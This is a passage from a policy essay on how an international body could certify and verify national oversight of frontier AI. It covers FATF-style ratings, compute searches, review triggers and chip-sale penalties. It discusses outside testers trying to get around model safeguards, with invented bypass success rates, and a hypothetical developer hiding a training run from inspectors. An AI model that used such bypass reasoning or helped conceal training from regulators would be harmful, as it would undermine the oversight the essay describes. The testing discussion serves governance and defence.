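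Politicians have been vaguer. In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring governments together when models cross capability thresholds (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The countries included Germany, Canada, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, Stanciuc (*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026) counted 21 countries and noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. The statement doesn't commit its signatories to creating the institution, and other leaders can still sign.

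On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to hold governments to the deadline. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published a day after his speech, examines how the two leading AI powers might check each other's commitments.

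The United States and China have been taking other approaches. In October the White House and several leading AI companies released a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes it as a path towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions unanswered. China has backed a World AI Cooperation Organisation. In July, 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, signed its founding agreement (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026).

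### One organisation or a network?

Rival bodies are already forming, so it may be better not to wait for a single international body. Trager and colleagues point out that national regulators, regional bodies, airlines and airports, rather than the UN's aviation agency, are directly responsible for most flight safety, and they reinforce one another's standards. A network of AI regulators could similarly start with whoever is willing, and no government could veto it. If one regulator became too friendly with a developer, others might still catch the problem.

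Parts of a network already exist. In November, Britain and Norway agreed to explore sharing methods for testing advanced AI, although the agreement isn't legally binding (UK Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A UN body would probably take much longer to set up. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) notes that American and Chinese policy statements disagree about the role the UN should have.

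In a network, some jobs may belong to nobody. Two institutes can share what they learn from models they can access, but neither has a duty to look for suspicious data centres in a third country or a right to enter them. If each used its own grading method, their ratings of countries would not be comparable. Testing and incident reports seem well suited to a network, while ratings and searches probably need one body with a clear mandate. FATF combines the two approaches, since regional bodies carry out many of the reviews using a common method.

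### Rating results, and rating them again

Governments can copy an AI law in a few months, so a review that only read laws would soon have little left to find. FATF's experience supports a separate grade for results, since countries with nearly perfect laws have got very different ones. Trager and colleagues also expect certification to include something like FATF's effectiveness ratings. For AI, the results might be that:

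- the regulator hears about serious incidents within days, and discovers some that companies haven't reported;
- a developer's safeguards hold up when outsiders try to get around them;
- the regulator can delay or stop a dangerous release, and knows enough to decide when it should;
- nobody can train a frontier model in the country without the regulator's knowledge.

Assessors should be able to raise or lower these grades between full reviews. Otherwise, governments will have the same reason to put legislation first as they do under FATF's follow-up rules. Regular re-rating would need more visits, so a regime short of money might re-rate only results that were poor in the last review or have probably changed since.

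Pol's criticism of FATF would still apply, because these results are only steps towards safety, and catastrophes are too rare for anyone to check whether better grades mean greater safety.

Near misses are more common, and Guterres has asked governments to be more open about them. But a country that reports many near misses may be looking harder than its neighbours. Assessors could partly correct for this by comparing what the regulator knows with what independent researchers find. If researchers find 20 incidents involving a country's developers and the regulator already knew about five of them, the regulator probably hears about roughly a quarter of incidents, whatever the true total is. This assumes the researchers' 20 are typical, which they might not be, since outsiders mostly see what happens in public.

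### Searching for undeclared computing

IAEA inspectors missed Iraq's weapons programme because they checked only what Iraq had declared. An AI regime could make the same mistake if it inspected only licensed data centres while a developer trained its most dangerous model elsewhere.

Computing power is the obvious thing to monitor because frontier models need a great deal of it. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says governments can control where AI chips go or change how they are designed. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* adds that data centres and their power sources are easy to see, and that an agreement could require operators to produce logs of how they have used them.

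Inspectors might have to worry about quite small sites. If a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice, a thousand chips would reach the 10²⁴ operations that Trager and colleagues suggest as a threshold in 29 days. An operator with 900 chips wouldn't need a data centre licence under their example, but would reach the threshold only three days later. At California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, a thousand chips would take nearly eight years, so inspectors could concentrate on much larger sites. But developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing, so a high threshold may miss dangerous models. A developer could also split a large training run between several small sites.

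Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its chips are doing, since the same chips can train a model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, describes a scheme in which data centres would contain hardware used only for verification. The governments would also build a shared data centre, checked by each side, that could run computations on secret data without revealing it. In principle, the shared centre could then confirm that a developer's records matched its declaration without either government seeing the other's model. Shih and colleagues discuss approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and warn that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing.

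Governments will worry about espionage, with some reason. States with less advanced industries are believed to have used the IAEA to learn technological secrets. If negotiators can't agree on intrusive checks, they may leave out any activity that can't be verified without them. The 1963 test ban treaty didn't cover underground nuclear tests because negotiators couldn't agree on such checks. An AI agreement might similarly cover only the number of chips in large declared data centres.

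Even good searches for training would leave gaps. A government could steal a finished model, which is a set of files, and run it with far less computing than its developer used to train it. Trager and colleagues also limit their plan to civilian AI, because they expect military arms control to take longer. A government that wanted to hide a training run could put it under the defence ministry, just as North Korea said its suspected waste stores were military.

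The IAEA seldom used its power to visit undeclared places, partly because asking to do so amounted to an accusation. An AI body could avoid this problem by visiting a few undeclared sites in every country each year, some of them chosen at random. A random visit would not imply suspicion, although a country that was hiding something would still object to it.

### Testing without the government's help

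The results of the shell company experiments differed from FATF's ratings, and a similar outcome test would suit the licensing rules for data centres. Researchers could pose as an unlicensed company and email operators around the world, asking to rent enough chips to train a frontier model. They could vary the emails at random, as in the shell company experiments, and count how many operators asked for a licence.

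Public models are easier still to test, because anyone can open an account. Testers could ask for the kinds of help that a developer claims to block. They could do this in several languages, because a regulator that tested only in English would miss problems in others. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN scientific panel has found that models perform much worse and can be less safe in many languages, from African ones to Caribbean creoles.

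These tests would often involve deceiving companies, and a successful one might produce instructions for a weapon. Testers would therefore need legal protection, secure storage for their results and an agreement to give developers time to fix a weakness before anyone publishes it. But developers and governments might use that agreement to delay bad news indefinitely.

Another difficulty is that most countries have at most one large developer. Even the shell company experiments, which covered several firms in a typical country, gave noisy results for single countries. Testers can measure one model's safeguards precisely by making 500 attempts on it, but they'll learn much less about whether the country's regulator contributed to those safeguards, since a careful company might do well in a country that supervises nobody.

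Realistic requests from ordinary accounts also make tests harder for a model to detect, but they can't reach models that a company uses only internally. The leaders who signed the September call want companies to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess risks. That would help with internal models, though the company would then know who was testing it and when.

### Who assesses, and when

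Full-time assessors, like the IAEA's inspectors, could probably judge more consistently than the officials FATF borrows from other governments. But borrowed officials take what they learn back to their ministries and put pressure on one another. An AI body could keep some of both advantages by having permanent staff investigate and draft the report and member governments debate it.

Hiring assessors would be difficult, because many of the people who can judge a frontier developer's safety tests work for frontier developers. An assessor who hopes to join a developer next year has a reason to judge it leniently. Barring assessors from working for developers for a couple of years after they leave their post would reduce this conflict of interest, but would also deter some of the best candidates.

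The body could also publish its draft ratings, with a short reason for every later change, so that outsiders wouldn't have to guess at the reasons as they did with FATF's leaked drafts. Governments might respond by lobbying assessors before the draft is written. Drafts on AI could also contain details that would help someone steal a model, but the body could withhold those details and still publish the ratings.

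A good record shouldn't earn a country lighter reviews, because a leading country can retreat quickly, as the United States did on foreign bribery. It makes more sense to base scrutiny on how much frontier development takes place in a country. One objection is that this punishes success, and the countries concerned may be able to block it. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. This might persuade them to join, but it would also give them a say in how closely the body inspects them, so at a minimum a country shouldn't vote on its own review.

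FATF's six-year cycle is far too slow for AI. The September call's idea of convening governments when models cross a capability threshold suggests an alternative, in which certain events trigger a review:

- A model passes an agreed test of dangerous capability, such as breaking into a well-defended company network unaided.
- A developer starts a training run much larger than any the country has supervised before.
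- A serious incident occurs.

The assessors would examine how the regulator responded, for instance whether it had seen the test results before the model's release, rather than evaluate the whole country again. If ten developers each triggered four reviews a year, and each review took five people three months, the reviews would require 600 months of work a year, or 50 full-time assessors, which an international organisation could afford. But because each review would take three months, some reports would come out after the developer had replaced the model.

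A bigger problem is that if a bad test result triggers a review, a developer may test less to avoid one, and its government may not complain. So independent testers would have to run some of the tests, and every country that hosts a frontier developer would need at least a short review each year. The yearly review would also catch models that became more dangerous after release because somebody built new tools on them.

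### Cutting off chips and customers

A finding is more likely to change a government's behaviour if the government knows in advance what will follow. Without preset rules, governments can put off a decision for years, as the IAEA's board did over Iran. An AI regime could publish a schedule of consequences, such as a public warning after three months, a halt to new chip sales after six and a loss of market access after 12.

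Trager and colleagues suggest a way to make members carry out such threats. Governments usually prefer to let others bear the cost of punishing a violator. Under this plan, a country could get a certificate only if its laws already restricted trade with uncertified countries. If a country lost its certificate, the restrictions would apply by default, and a government that wanted to exempt a friendly country would have to change its law. They also cite research finding that treaties with enforcement provisions linked to trade or finance are the most likely to achieve their aims.

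Severe automatic penalties would, however, give governments a reason to contest every borderline grade, as the grey list has done with FATF's low ratings. A government that fears the penalty may also produce paperwork instead of results. The bigger the penalty, the more it matters that assessors are independent and that outsiders can see the draft ratings.

Deciding which products a ban covers would also be hard. A carmaker in a certified country might use an uncertified country's model to design its brakes, and customs officers couldn't tell. Software crosses borders easily, and once a company publishes a model's weights, other countries can't stop people from downloading them. A workable ban would probably cover only large online AI services and chips.

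Chips are the better target because they are physical and a few suppliers control their production, but chips already installed would keep working. Trager and colleagues also mention a political problem, though only briefly. They expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for buying chips, because existing export controls also depend on other factors, such as rivalry between states. China, for example, could open its data centres to inspectors, earn a certificate and still not be able to buy the best chips. If exporters won't promise to sell to certified countries, certification will be worth much less to the countries whose participation matters most.

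At the Barbados summit, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that models should be sold only if the buyer can cut them off in an emergency. President Macron of France argued by video that access to markets should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call, which he said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. The Paris Call is too vague to be a test for market access, but a ban on products that failed an independent safety test would be easier to apply than a ban on whole countries.

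### Help for countries with few experts

A country whose regulator has no engineers can't be expected to assess frontier models, and threatening it won't help it get them. Under Trager and colleagues' plan, the new organisation could monitor companies directly for governments that asked it to. Guterres has proposed a global fund to build AI expertise. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed regional pools of chips to give poorer countries access to a basic level of computing power.

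Help would be useful even in countries with no large AI developer, because they may host data centres and are the best places to test models in local languages. These countries have also had little say so far. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at July's UN dialogue on AI had never taken part in any discussion about AI.

An organisation that monitors a country's developer has a conflict of interest if it also grades how well the country supervises that developer, because it is grading its own work. Giving the two tasks to separate departments would help a little, and using outside assessors for the grading would help more.

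Capacity-building for AI also carries a risk that training bank inspectors doesn't. Learning to test whether a model will help with cyberattacks also teaches a person how to get that help, and chips that can test models can sometimes train them. Regulators should still be trained, but shared computing pools should follow the same licensing rules as any other data centre. Some governments might also use the shortage of experts as a permanent excuse for not doing the work themselves, so assistance should come with dates by which their regulators take over.

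### A hypothetical country under three reviews

A hypothetical example with invented numbers illustrates how much these features matter. A country has copied a model AI law word for word, and the law contains all 20 provisions that the international standard requires. The country has a regulator with five staff and hosts one large developer, which is one of its biggest taxpayers.

| | Laws alone | Laws and results, as FATF rates them | With outcome tests and searches |
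|---|---|---|---|
| Required legal provisions | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Regulator hears about incidents | Not rated | Moderate | Low |
| Safeguards hold up | Not rated | Substantial | Low |
| Regulator can stop a dangerous release | Not rated | Moderate | Moderate |
| No training without its knowledge | Not rated | Substantial | Low |

A review of laws alone gives the country full marks, the same as a neighbour with 200 experienced staff.

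FATF-style assessors visit for two weeks and do better. They learn that the regulator has approved every licence application and has heard of only one incident, which it learned about from a newspaper. They mark it down for both. But the developer shows them a thorough report on its safeguards, in which it states that fewer than 2% of attempts to get around them succeed, and the regulator has a tidy register of licensed training runs. A strict team might want more evidence, since the burden of proof is on the country, but a team that spends two weeks mostly talking to officials could easily be satisfied.

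Under the third regime, testers use ordinary accounts and try 500 times to get around the safeguards. They succeed 15% of the time in English and 45% of the time in the national language, in which the developer had hardly tested. Independent researchers also list eight incidents the regulator had never heard of.

Searchers then compare the developer's electricity use with its declared equipment. The site draws 120 megawatts, but the 50,000 declared chips need only about 70 megawatts, at 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling. The other 50 megawatts could run about 36,000 more chips, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in under three months. Ordinary servers could also be using that electricity, but when inspectors visit, they find a second hall and logs of a large training run that the developer never reported.

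These findings point to different remedies. The regulator probably meant well, but it needs engineers. The developer concealed a training run from the regulator, so the developer needs a penalty rather than advice. A review that ended with a rating of "moderate" might have led to a training course for the regulator, which wouldn't have addressed the developer's concealment.

The government might refuse to let the inspectors in, especially if the developer threatened to move abroad. Other governments could respond by halting chip sales, and a country of this size would probably give way.

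### When the most important countries are the hardest to pressure

That threat would be much less credible if the developer were in California or Beijing. The leading frontier developers are mostly in the United States and China, and neither country signed the September call. A regime could certify a hundred countries and still not cover most of the training runs that worry people.

FATF has a version of this problem with the United States, but most money launderers are spread across many countries. For AI, a few exempt members could make the rest of the regime almost irrelevant.

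Market access is also harder to use against a country that leads the industry. If other governments shut out American models, their own businesses would lose some of the best products available. Suppose the certified countries together buy 80% of the world's AI services, so that losing certification would be disastrous for a country that exports AI. If one country that accounts for half of those purchases leaves, the rest control only 40% of the market, and some of them will be tempted to follow. Trager and colleagues accept that the departure of a few key markets might set off a cascade that weakened or ended the strictest form of their plan.

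AI may be a harder case than nuclear power or aviation. The established nuclear powers all wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, so they could agree on inspecting everyone else. The main AI powers are rivals, and each would like to use inspections to see inside the others' best laboratories. But they share an interest in preventing global catastrophes and in keeping small groups from using AI to threaten them, so a narrow agreement on those risks seems more plausible than general certification.

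An agreement between the United States and China could rely on retaliation, since each could resume whatever the other had secretly continued. Downs and colleagues' model of punishment for cheating shows what this would require. Suppose a cheat gains 1 unit of advantage a month until the other side finds out after *d* months, and then loses 2 units a month for a year. If each month counts for 5% less than the one before (so δ is 0.95), cheating doesn't pay as long as

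1 + δ + … + δᵈ⁻¹ ≤ 2 × (δᵈ + … + δᵈ⁺¹¹)

With these invented numbers, the condition holds if detection takes 12 months or less and fails at 13. Quick detection therefore matters as much as the size of the penalty. The model also assumes that retaliation can undo the cheater's advantage. If a year's lead in AI were permanent, even a very long punishment might not deter anyone.

The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* traces the new talks between the United States and China to the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. It warns that competition over chips, markets and military uses makes the talks vulnerable to disputes over access and verification. An early agreement might cover something both governments can check without seeing a model, such as the size and power use of the largest data centres.

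Other countries have some influence through access to their markets. Large technology companies changed their privacy practices to keep access to the European market, without any change in American law. A group of countries with enough customers could likewise require an independent safety test before a model goes on sale there, and a developer might find it cheaper to meet that standard everywhere. The requirement would put pressure on American companies even if the US government objected, although the government could retaliate on their behalf. It would have less effect on a Chinese developer that publishes its models for anyone to download, because such a developer may have few foreign sales to lose.

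Pressure could also come from within a country. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 staff from several rival AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "pace" AI development. British reformers found it easier to replace the country's bribery laws after foreign reviewers had criticised them, and published findings about American AI oversight might help reformers in the United States. The tax case is a warning, though, because the United States pushed other countries towards automatic exchange of tax information and then didn't join.

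Of these features, outcome tests would probably survive best if the United States and China both stayed out. Testers in Nairobi or Oslo can buy access to an American model or download a Chinese one, try to get around its safeguards and publish the results without an invitation from either government. But outside testers can't see an unreleased model or enter a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia, so checking the most advanced systems still requires the two governments' consent.
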